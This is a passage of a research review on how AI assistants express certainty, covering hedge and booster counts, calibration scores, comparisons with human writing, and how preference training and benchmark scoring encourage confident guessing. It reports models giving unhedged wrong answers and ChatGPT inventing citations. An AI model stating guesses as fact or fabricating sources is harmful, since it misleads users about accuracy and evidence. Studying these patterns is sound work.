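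The accuracy of hedged answers may be too low for a different reason. The list of hedges includes "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which appeared 1,931 times. If a model wrote such a phrase and chose no option, its reply was closer to an abstention than to a hedged answer and could not be correct. Counting such replies as wrong would lower the 32 percent.

Errors on multiple-choice questions also look different from errors in ordinary use. A model with no relevant information still has a one in four chance of picking the right answer from options somebody else wrote. On an open question, it has to produce the name or date itself, and a wrong one can look as specific as a right one.

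### Unprompted wording in 2026

The closest recent test of how models mark certainty by default is *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026). It put 142 open-ended factual questions to five open-weight models: Gemma 3, Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. It didn't ask for certainty markers, and the only general instruction was to answer "accurately and concisely". Each question came in a complete version and in a version with its main subject removed.

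Two of the researchers labelled the wording of each answer as "hedged" (phrases such as "I think" and "might"), "assertive" (words such as "definitely") or "qualified" (everything else, including plain statements). Of the more than 500 wrong answers, 24.7 percent were hedged, 73.2 percent were qualified and 2.1 percent, or about 11 answers, were assertive. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61 percent for Gemma 4 to 83 percent for Nemotron 3 Super.

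The complete questions are the fairest comparison with the 2023 results. The models answered 39 percent of these incorrectly, and they hedged 22 percent of their wrong answers and 8 percent of their right ones. Out of every 100 answers, about 14 had a hedge, and nine of those were wrong. The other 86 had no hedge, and 30 of those were wrong. A hedge was again a fairly good sign that an answer was wrong, but most wrong answers had no hedge.

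That is nearly three times the 5 percent of answers that had any marker under the plain prompt in 2023. An open question leaves room for a sentence, while "Answer:" leaves almost none, so the difference doesn't show that models had become more cautious. The instruction to be concise may also have reduced hedging.

Another problem is that the label "qualified" includes answers with "likely" and "generally". Most definitions count "likely" as a hedge, so the headline figure of 75.3 percent for wrong answers without a hedge is somewhat too high, as Sadi and colleagues acknowledge.

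The labels were also hard to settle. When the two raters scored the wording of the same answers, their agreement was at first only 0.498 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. After they reread the definitions and scored the answers again, kappa rose to 1.0. This shows that they were now applying the same rule, but the rule could still be a bad one. For a different label in the same study, both raters had counted requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers later had to recode 247 replies as abstentions.

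Fourteen of the questions, taken from a multiple-choice test, also referred to answer options that the models were not given. Excluding these fourteen lowers the error rate on complete questions from 39 to 34 percent.

### Boosters in a prescribed format

Boosters were too rare in that test to show how accurate confident answers are. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which has more of them, studies questions on which a model's own knowledge may conflict with another source. It tests a method in which one part of the answer gives what the model believes "as far as I know", and it groups those claims by the certainty words used with them. Because the method prescribes the form of the answer, the results don't show how models mark certainty by default.

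| Wording | Qwen: answers | Qwen: right | Llama: answers | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No such word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Confident wording was a better sign of a correct answer here than in 2023. The Qwen model was right 62 percent of the time overall, and its answers with boosters were 18 points more accurate than that. The Llama model was right 60 percent of the time, and its answers with boosters were 11 points more accurate. The gap in 2023 was about eight points, but the questions and the task were different, so it is hard to credit the improvement to the models.

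Repeating the earlier calculation with the same counts shows which markers the wrong answers had. In the table, "I believe" and "likely" count as hedges.

| Wrong answers | With a booster | With a hedge | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, 2023, markers mostly requested | 17% | 17% | 66% |
| Qwen, 2026, prescribed format | 13% | 14% | 73% |
| Llama, 2026, prescribed format | 31% | 41% | 28% |
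| Five models, 2026, default wording | 2% | 25% | 73% |

The Qwen model closely matches the 2023 average. The Llama model marked most of its errors, but put a booster on nearly a third of them. In the default answers, boosters almost disappear, and most errors are plain statements or have only a weak qualifier. The 2023 finding that most wrong answers have no hedge has therefore held up best. The finding that a wrong answer was as likely to have a booster as a hedge seems to depend on asking for markers.

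### Commercial models under a plain prompt

In 2025, Tao and colleagues tested some of the assistants that most people use, which neither of these 2026 studies covers. They gave the assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, three sets of open questions. They asked each question once with a plain prompt and once with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain, then used their mapper to turn the wording of each answer into a confidence value.

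They report two measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer sounds surer than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means that the wording doesn't help at all. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by how confident they sound, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

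Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. An ECE of 0.47 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 47 percentage points on average. The table gives the results for SimpleQA, on which GPT-5-mini gets about 20 percent of questions right.

| Model | AUROC, plain | AUROC, asked to hedge | ECE, plain | ECE, asked to hedge |
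|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Under the plain prompt, seven of the ten models in the main comparison had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.55, so their default wording was almost no help in telling which answers were right. Sadi and colleagues found an equivalent figure of 0.56, using different models and human labellers. The result is more convincing because two such different methods agree.

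GPT-5-mini looks like an exception on only one question set, and its AUROC falls to 0.54 and 0.57 on the other two. The measure counts abstentions as zero confidence, so a model can score well on hard questions by declining to answer the ones it would get wrong, even if it never hedges the answers it gives.

The ECE figures need more caution because they depend on the score the mapper assigns to a plain statement, and its test set had too few high-confidence sentences to check that score well. A mapper that scored plain statements ten points lower would change the ECE of every model that mostly writes them. AUROC is less sensitive to this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

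The instruction to hedge helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal but hardly helped GPT-5. Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need a prompt to express it, which fits Claude Sonnet 4 much better than GPT-5. Even requested markers can be too coarse to distinguish degrees of doubt. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found that 13 models barely separated their markers by intrinsic confidence.

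Training can also change the default. In a separate experiment, Tao and colleagues sampled ten answers per question to estimate the intrinsic confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then trained it on sentences worded to match that confidence. Under the plain prompt, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, a set of general questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA. The training examples all came from 200 SimpleQA questions, so the model improved more on the question set it had not been trained on.

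### Guesses without a warning

The incomplete questions in *Wrong with Confidence* are a harder test of how models mark certainty by default, because the prompt itself gives reason for doubt. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?", but the expected answer stayed the same. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 34 percent of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the complete versions.

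The assistants' wording changed much less. They hedged 22 percent of their wrong answers to complete questions and 27 percent of their wrong answers to incomplete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also hedged more of their right answers when questions were incomplete, 16 percent compared with 8 percent, which made a hedge a slightly worse guide to errors.

Some of the shortened questions still contained enough information to identify the answer, so a model could reasonably answer those without a hedge. But when a question doesn't specify which chief the user means, a model that guesses could at least name the chief it assumed. Sadi and colleagues searched the 471 answers to incomplete questions and found 27 that stated such an assumption or pointed out the missing context before answering.

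## How assistants' hedging compares with human writing

When five models answered complete factual questions in 2026, they hedged roughly one in seven answers. People also make many claims without marking how certain they are, so this figure means little without a comparable one for human writing.

Existing comparisons give different results for different genres. Models hedged less than people in argumentative essays and persuasive chats. ChatGPT hedged more than people in research articles, though the count behind that result looks unreliable. None of these studies compares an assistant's answer with a person's answer to the same everyday question, so they can't show whether a chatbot hedges more or less than a knowledgeable friend would. The studies that name a model version all used versions released before 2025.

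*Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) counts markers in argumentative essays by ChatGPT and by British students. *Hedges and Boosters in AI and Human Writing* (Shalevska, 2024) compares essays by an older version of ChatGPT with human essays on 100 different topics. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) covers chats in which a model or a paid person tried to talk a quiz taker into choosing a particular answer.

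| | Student essays | Sample essays | Persuasive chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 145 essays | 100 essays | 3,107 chats |
| Model text | 145 essays by GPT-4 | 100 essays by GPT-3.5 | 3,414 chats by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3,598 by DeepSeek v3 |
| Counting method | Hyland's word list, with a hand check of every match | Mainly searches in AntConc, a text-analysis program | Hyland's hedges and two lists of degree words, without regard to context |
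| Hedges | Students used 2.8 times as many per word | People used more, and a wider range; GPT-3.5 often used "may" | People used roughly 40% more per word |
| Boosters | Students used 3.2 times as many per word | GPT-3.5 used none | Models used more maximizers, such as "absolutely" |

### Argumentative essays

The essays in Jiang and Hyland's study cover topics such as transport, boxing, the lottery and fox hunting. Per 500 words, the students used about eleven hedges and five boosters, while ChatGPT used about four hedges and one or two boosters. Both used a little over two hedges for every booster, so ChatGPT's markers leaned no further towards certainty than the students' did, but it made more statements with neither a hedge nor a booster.

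The two collections are nearly the same size (72,819 words for ChatGPT and 78,060 for the students), so the raw counts show where the difference comes from.

| Word or phrase | ChatGPT | Students |
|---|---|---|
| "would" | 18 | 599 |
| "could" | 111 | 225 |
| "may" | 95 | 196 |
| "might" | 24 | 23 |
| "often" | 125 | 49 |
| "perhaps", "probably", "possibly", "maybe" | 6 | 86 |
| "in my opinion" | 0 | 19 |
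| "must" | 83 | 84 |
| "certainly", "clearly", "surely" | 0 | 60 |
| "think", "believe" | 6 | 142 |

More than half of the gap in hedges comes from "would". One student wrote that if boxing were banned, many people would lose their jobs. In that sentence, "would" describes an imagined situation and doesn't necessarily express doubt. Jiang and Hyland discarded matches that weren't hedges, but their total of 599 probably still includes many conditionals.

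A clear difference remains when the count includes only the ten listed words that express possibility or probability: "could", "may", "might", "possible", "possibly", "perhaps", "probably", "maybe", "likely" and "unlikely". The students used them 8.1 times per thousand words and ChatGPT 3.7 times. This count excludes the frequency word "often", ChatGPT's most common hedge.

The booster figures also have problems. Hyland's scheme treats "think" and "believe" as boosters, although most research on language models treats "I think" as a hedge. Counting both words as hedges would raise the students' hedge count and still leave them with more than twice as many boosters as ChatGPT. "Must" can express a confident inference or an obligation, and essays about what the government ought to do probably contain many obligations. If "must" is excluded, the students use more than four times as many boosters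 as ChatGPT, rather than about three times as many.

Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Rhetorical distinctions*, also found fewer hedges, boosters and attitude markers (words such as "unfortunately") in ChatGPT's essays. This is not independent confirmation, because all five of Hyland's papers with Jiang on this subject use the same 290 essays, as Hyland (2026) explains in *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*.

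The papers also report different prompts for those essays. *Taking a stance* quotes one that casts ChatGPT as "an expert in academic writing", while Hyland's overview quotes one that casts it as a competent university student. A model could hedge differently in the two roles. Both prompts ask for "a persuasive writing style", so the essays don't show how ChatGPT argues by default. The abstract of *Taking a stance* describes the human texts as A-level essays, which British pupils write before university, but its methods section describes the writers as university students.

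Students are also an unusual standard. Jiang and Hyland note that the students used far more stance markers than published research articles do, perhaps because they were inexperienced and overdid it. But ChatGPT's essays also used the markers much less often than those articles, so the students' overuse can't explain the whole difference.

GPT-3.5's complete lack of boosters in Shalevska's study may be close to GPT-4's result in Jiang and Hyland's, though it looks more extreme. Shalevska's examples of missing boosters are "clearly", "definitely" and "certainly", none of which appears in GPT-4's 145 essays either. Most of the boosters that Jiang and Hyland found in those essays were less emphatic words such as "must", "certain", "known" and "establish", which a shorter list of boosters could easily leave out.

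### Persuasive chats and meetings

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, quiz takers answered ten two-option questions while chatting with a persuader. For each question, the persuader had to steer them towards either the right answer or the wrong one. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

The models' prompt discouraged caution. It set up a role-playing game, instructed the models to convince their partner, and ruled out disclaimers and apologies. It also called for short, fairly casual messages and mentioned that there would be typing errors. For trivia questions, it included the correct answer, so the models had little reason to be unsure of the facts. The results therefore show how the models used epistemic markers under this prompt, and provide little evidence of how Claude or DeepSeek normally answers a question.

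People used hedging terms roughly 40 percent more often than the models. In a separate analysis, Claude's hedge density was 0.60 lower than people's. If that figure is per 100 words, like the paper's plotted densities, people used about 2.1 hedges per 100 words and Claude about 1.5. Claude averaged 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for people, so on these estimates it used about one hedge per chat, while people used about one in every three chats. A quiz taker would therefore have seen more hedges from Claude, but also many more claims.

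The list of hedges includes "maybe" and "in my opinion" but not "I think" or "not sure", which are natural in casual chat. If people used these more than the models did, the true gap is larger than 40 percent.

The study uses "boosters" to mean words for a high degree, such as "very", "deeply" and "so". Claude used 0.46 fewer of them per 100 words than people did, but that doesn't mean it was less certain, because boosters can also strengthen doubt, as in "very unsure". The list also includes "right", "too" and "well", which have many other uses, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this made the list less reliable.

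The study counted eight maximizers, which are words for the top end of a scale, such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally". Claude used about 0.15 more of them per 100 words than people did, or roughly one extra in every ten chats. DeepSeek used them more often than Claude.

Neither list contains "definitely", the clearest booster in the models' messages. In the four sample chats the paper prints for each kind of persuader, Claude wrote "definitely" five times, DeepSeek three times, and the human persuaders never. Twelve selected chats can't establish a rate, but they suggest that the word lists missed much of the certainty the models expressed.

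Liu and colleagues also tested whether these words helped explain why Claude was more persuasive. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude wanted 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. The researchers estimated how many more maximizers Claude used, then how much more often quiz takers complied as the density of maximizers rose:

0.15 × 10.4 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

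The paper gives 1.5 points because it uses unrounded figures. Maximizers could therefore account for about a fifth of Claude's advantage. Hedge density did not predict compliance. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they warn that maximizers may be a proxy for other, unmeasured features of the models' writing.

Human facilitators in design meetings also hedged more than a model. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compares their turns with facilitation written by a Llama model. The human turns had a higher density of hedging and empathy words, but the effect was small (a correlation of 0.20), and at least half of the turns on each side had no such words. People used 116 hedges and 3 empathy words, while Llama used 94 hedges and 30 empathy words. Because the test combined the two categories, Llama's extra empathy words probably made the difference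 in hedging look smaller.

### Research articles

*Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics* (Pham, 2026) found the opposite in research articles. It compared 100 articles from two linguistics journals with articles that an unspecified version of ChatGPT wrote on the same topics. ChatGPT used 34.3 hedges per 10,000 words, and the human authors used 20.6. Boosters were about equally common, at 9.6 for ChatGPT and 9.0 for the human authors.

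Pham's figure for the human articles is suspiciously low, at 15 hedges in an average article of about 7,300 words. That is a tenth of the density in the student essays. Jiang and Hyland did find that students use more markers than researchers, but a tenfold difference is hard to believe in a genre known for careful claims. Pham's search also found linking words such as "however" and "therefore" only about once in every 470 words of the human articles, so it probably missed many markers. If it missed the same proportion in both collections, ChatGPT's rate would still be higher, but the proportions may differ.

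Length could also affect the result. The prompt asked for 5,000 words, but ChatGPT's articles averaged about 2,300. A short article has less room for details of methods and data, so general discussion and recommendations can take up a larger share of it. Those parts tend to contain more hedges, as in one of Pham's examples from ChatGPT, "Future research might explore more disciplines".

The table converts the available counts to the same unit. The chat figures are the estimates derived above.

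| Per 100 words | Model's hedges | People's hedges | Model's boosters | People's boosters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays, GPT-4 | 0.75 | 2.13 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Persuasive chats, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 1.5 | about 2.1 | no comparable count | no comparable count |
| Linguistics articles, ChatGPT | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The amount people hedge varies more between rows than the gap between people and the model in any single row. Some of that variation comes from the counting methods, but a claim that models hedge "less than humans" still depends heavily on which humans the researchers chose.

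### Why the booster results differ

The studies' results seem to differ most on boosters. GPT-3.5 used none, GPT-4 used a third as many as students did, ChatGPT used about as many as linguists did, and Claude used more maximizers than paid persuaders did.

Studies disagree partly because they count different words. "Clearly" expresses certainty about a claim, whereas "completely" describes how far something goes. A study that counts "completely" can find an increase where one that counts "clearly" finds none.

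The essays and chats also differ in genre and instructions. "Absolutely" is less likely to appear in an academic essay than in a hurried chat about a quiz question. The request to persuade can't explain the contrast by itself, because both the chat prompt and GPT-4's essay prompt included it. But the essay prompt also assigned an academic role, while the chat prompt asked for a casual tone without disclaimers.

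The model also matters. DeepSeek used more maximizers than Claude on the same task and in the same style of chat, although some of its quiz questions were different. This is the closest these studies come to varying only the model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on different topics for different researchers, so comparing them can't show whether the newer version became more assertive.

Finally, each study used a different kind of human writer. Students defending an opinion in 500 words used "of course" and "surely" 55 times, and they have more reason to use such phrases than linguists writing for expert reviewers. GPT-4 might have looked quite emphatic compared with the linguists, and Claude might have looked less emphatic compared with people who have strong opinions about the question.

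### Fewer opinions, more sources

Some hedges, such as "I think" and "in my opinion", use the first person, which ChatGPT almost never did in these two studies. In Jiang and Hyland's study, students used "I" 243 times and ChatGPT used it once. Pham found 156 first-person words in the human articles and none in ChatGPT's.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that a model also removed the first-person voice from human drafts when it edited them. The tendency to avoid the first person is stronger in essays and articles than in conversation, since "I am confident" was the most common booster in the 2023 exam answers.

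ChatGPT's articles contained more evidentials than human ones, with 34.5 per 10,000 words against 16.7 in Pham's count. Most were citations of earlier research, but ChatGPT's citations were often inaccurate or fictitious. An invented citation is worse than a plain statement without a source, because it misleads readers about where the claim comes from.

A similar shift appears when people write with a model's help. In a user study in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, participants who relied heavily on a model appealed to expert opinion and statistics more than those who wrote unaided. The researchers had a language model classify the arguments and did not count evidentials such as "according to", so the result is only indirect evidence of how often they appear.

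### Larger studies of style

Larger studies suggest that the differences in hedging are part of a broader difference in style. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Brown and colleagues gave six models the first 500 words of human texts, asked for 500 more, and measured 66 features of grammar and vocabulary. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), instruction-tuned models used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) 1.5 to 2 times as often as people.

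Nouns like "reduction" can make a claim sound settled without any booster. "This policy may reduce crime" expresses doubt, but "the policy's reduction of crime" assumes the effect is real and leaves no obvious place for "may". A word list would record one fewer hedge but miss this added assumption. The summary gives no separate figures for hedges, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

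Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the first 500 words of human-written texts to continue. They compared each result with the human author's continuation. One of their scales runs from "involved" writing, which resembles conversation, to "informational" writing. Verbs such as "assume" and "believe" move a text towards the involved end, as do present-tense verbs and the pronoun "you".

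Most models moved the English texts towards the informational end of the scale, which is consistent with the shortage of personal hedges in ChatGPT's essays. But the scale combines many features, so a text can move along it without losing any hedges. With some prompts and temperature settings, some models stayed very close to the original style. The essays' impersonal tone may therefore depend partly on the prompt.

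## How preference training changes tone

A language model first learns its tone from the text it is trained to predict. In their 2023 work on markers in prompts, Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of this tone in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, by counting phrases in the part taken from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer websites.

| Phrases | Per million words of questions | Per million words of answers |
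|---|---|---|
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |

Answers had about four hedging phrases for every booster, while questions had slightly more boosters than hedging phrases. Somebody who answers a question about a broken program usually hasn't seen the computer, so they use "It could be" to suggest a possible cause. The person asking often uses "I'm sure" to rule a cause out, which happened 22 times in the sample.

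Even "100%" is a poor sign of certainty on these websites. Zhou and colleagues read 100 passages containing it, excluding computer code. Only three expressed complete certainty, and 44 contained a negation, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

The counts suggest that a model trained only to continue such pages would hedge more than it boosts when it writes an answer. But they cover only a few phrases on mostly technical websites, and a base model also learns from textbooks, news and fiction, where the balance may differ.

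### Base models and assistants

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes three methods for turning a base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains the model one token at a time, while preference training uses whole responses and also shows the model which kinds to avoid. The third, newer method rewards answers that a program can check. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style.

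His own example shows how much style can change without any change in epistemic markers. He gave two models the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and neither used a hedge or a booster in completing it. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and continued with notes about gambling law and plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, also named Bush and added the dates of his two terms.

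Zhou and colleagues extended their study of exam answers to models at earlier stages of training to find out when the use of markers changes. They compared base, instruction-tuned and RLHF-trained versions of GPT-3, and compared base LLaMA-2 models with the assistants Meta built from them. The base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges than boosters, and the RLHF models did the reverse. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the preference for boosters arises during RLHF.

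Only the GPT-3 comparison separates RLHF from instruction tuning, because the LLaMA-2 assistants had been through both. The smallest LLaMA-2 assistant was also an exception in the main test, using more hedges than boosters despite its RLHF training. Most of the prompts asked for markers, and assistants follow such requests better than base models do, so part of the difference may come from how well the models followed the prompts.

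### What a reward model scores highly

RLHF affects tone through the reward model, whose scores the assistant learns to raise. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They gave it questions about capital cities, paired with responses that used 30 common phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

In the standard design of a reward model, the gap between the scores of two responses gives the probability that a rater would prefer the first:

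P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If OpenAssistant's model follows that design, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged responses corresponds to a preference of more than 99 percent, and the 3.21-point gap between plain and boosted responses corresponds to a preference of 96 percent.

These figures are extreme, and the test may have exaggerated them. The paper describes each response as a marker such as "I think it's". If no city followed the marker, the model was scoring fragments, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" looks more like a failure to answer than a hedged answer. Even with a city, such a short reply gives the model little to score besides the marker.

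Taken at face value, the scores explain why hedges would become rarer. They don't obviously explain why boosters would become more common, since boosters scored well below plain statements. But boosters could still become more common than hedges, as the example below shows. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Under the standard penalty, ideal training would multiply the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The example uses invented starting shares and a β of 3.

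| Response | Share before training | Reward | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 50% | 4.03 | 82% |
| Booster | 20% | 0.82 | 11% |
| Hedge | 30% | −1.86 | 7% |

Hedges are more common than boosters before training but less common afterwards, even though the share of boosters almost halves. So even if RLHF models use more boosters than hedges, training may have discouraged both.

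The result is different when a prompt requires a marker, as many of the exam prompts did. If plain statements are ruled out and the rewards stay the same, boosters rise from 40 to 62 percent of the remaining responses. A preference against hedges could then produce more boosters because the model has to use one or the other. In ordinary conversation, where the model can omit markers, the same preference would mostly produce plain statements. This matches the scarcity of boosters in the default answers from 2026.

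### Hedges in the preference data

Zhou and colleagues also counted hedges and boosters in the preference data used to train the reward model. They compared how often these appeared in the text that each comparison marked as better ("chosen") and in the text marked as worse ("rejected"). The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, assuming one chosen and one rejected text per comparison.

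| Marker | Chosen texts with it | Rejected texts with it | Chance that a text with it was rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 53% |
| Booster | 2.72% | 2.95% | 52% |

A text that had no effect on the raters would have a 50 percent chance of rejection. The bias against hedges is statistically significant but small, and the bias against boosters is nearly as large. In direct comparisons, plain texts had a 9 percent advantage over both hedged and boosted ones, and hedged texts won 8 percent less often than boosted ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty and have no bias in favour of certainty, but these counts don't sufficiently support the claim of a bias against uncertainty.

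Preference ratings don't separate the effect of a hedge from the quality of the text around it. In the exam study, hedged answers were wrong more often than others, so a rater who rejected one may have been objecting to the error rather than to "I'm not sure". A fairer test would show raters the same answer with and without the hedge.

The search patterns are another weak point. The researchers wrote them for exam answers and warn that other kinds of text may need different patterns, but the preference data include summaries and conversations.

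It is also unclear how much of the data records human judgment. Three of the four datasets come from OpenAI and Anthropic: comparisons of answers, ratings of summaries, and conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. The name of the fourth, "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", suggests that models wrote its texts. Its preferences may also have come from a rule, such as always choosing the stronger model's answer, in which case they would not be evidence of what people like.

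A slight tendency in the data also doesn't easily explain the enormous gaps in the reward model's scores. The model may have learned to treat certain phrases as signs of a poor answer, then penalized them heavily when they appeared with almost no other text. Whatever the cause, the scores are better evidence of how training pushes an assistant than of what its raters prefer.

### Errors that raters miss in assertive text

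Raters with no preference for an assertive tone could still encourage it by overlooking mistakes in assertive answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Except in a baseline condition, a hidden instruction told the models to sound either cautious and unfamiliar with the topic or authoritative and knowledgeable.

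Crowd workers marked each text for factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. Both sets of figures leave out responses in which the model refused to answer.

| Requested tone | Texts with a factual error, crowd workers | Texts with a factual error, researchers | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
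| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, while the crowd workers found the fewest there. Part of the difference in true errors comes from length, since the cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. But length can't easily explain why crowd workers reported fewer errors in the texts that had more.

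The percentages in the last column are only rough detection rates, because some of the crowd workers' reports may have been false alarms. The expert sample was also small, so the differences in true error rates could be partly due to chance. Its percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious texts, 12 in 59 baseline texts and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The researchers could see the tone of the texts they checked, which may have influenced them too.

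Training on such ratings would do little to discourage errors in assertive text, and it might also reward the tone itself. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores from a separate group of raters. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of cause is unclear, since a good answer may sound assertive because it is good. The question about tone added to this uncertainty by asking how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, because sound content can make a response persuasive.

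This result is consistent with the slight bias against boosters if "assertive" can also describe answers without them. When told to be assertive, one model answered a question about sloe gin with a list of ingredients and instructions. The printed extract contains only plain statements, with no "definitely" or "certainly", and plain statements also had the highest scores from the OpenAssistant reward model.

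Hosking and colleagues present preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness, based on a comparison of two models. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Cohere's commercial model, Command 52B. Meta trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores by another method. But both models learned from preferences in some form, and they also differed in size, developer and training data.

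The sloe gin question also shows that RLHF doesn't make every answer bolder. Without an instruction about tone, Command gave a recipe, while Llama 2 warned that making the drink "may not be legal in all jurisdictions" and suggested safe alternatives. The researchers had instructed Llama 2 to be safe in a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request), which may account for some of this caution.

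In an earlier part of the study, covering 900 texts, refusing a reasonable request lowered raters' overall scores more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors. Training on those scores also creates an incentive for a model to answer when it should abstain.

### Why guessing pays in tests

Test scores create a similar incentive without any human raters. Developers compare their models on benchmarks, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual scoring encourages guesses. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns on average

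p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing therefore pays whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random from 365 days.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a one in four chance of guessing the right answer to each of the others. The first abstains on those 40 questions and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores 70, so it ranks higher on the benchmark despite giving its users 30 false answers.

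Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and charging t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. Below the threshold, "I don't know" is the better choice. The table shows the effect on a guess with a 60 percent chance of being right.

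| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for the guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, the model that guessed on 40 questions would score −20, while the one that abstained would still score 60.

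Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts. The researchers want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers, because a separate test for invented facts has little influence if every well-known ranking still rewards guessing.

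"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces factual errors to pretraining. It predicts that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model will invent answers for at least 20 percent of birthdays. The way answers are scored then influences whether the finished assistant gives the invented date or abstains.

The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but it applies more to abstaining than to hedging. A grader that only looks for the right name gives the same point to "I think it's Nouakchott" and "It's Nouakchott", so hedging doesn't lower the model's score. The argument explains why assistants answer when they should abstain better than it explains why they leave out "I think".

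The argument also assumes that benchmark scores shape training, either directly or through developers' choice of which version to release. That is plausible, but measuring the size of the effect would require training the same model under both scoring rules. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

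### Disclaimers and the chat template

Training can make one kind of caution more common while discouraging another. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight small base models with their instruction-tuned versions and counted disclaimers such as "I'm just a language model". The study dates from September 2026, but it used older models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with at most 9 billion parameters.

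Maczan ran the instruction-tuned models both with and without a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Every model received each of 40 prompts ten times per condition, and Claude Opus 4.8 labeled the 9,600 responses. The table shows the results for the ten prompts that invited a model to talk about itself.

| Condition | Responses with a disclaimer | Responses that claim feelings or experiences |
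|---|---|---|
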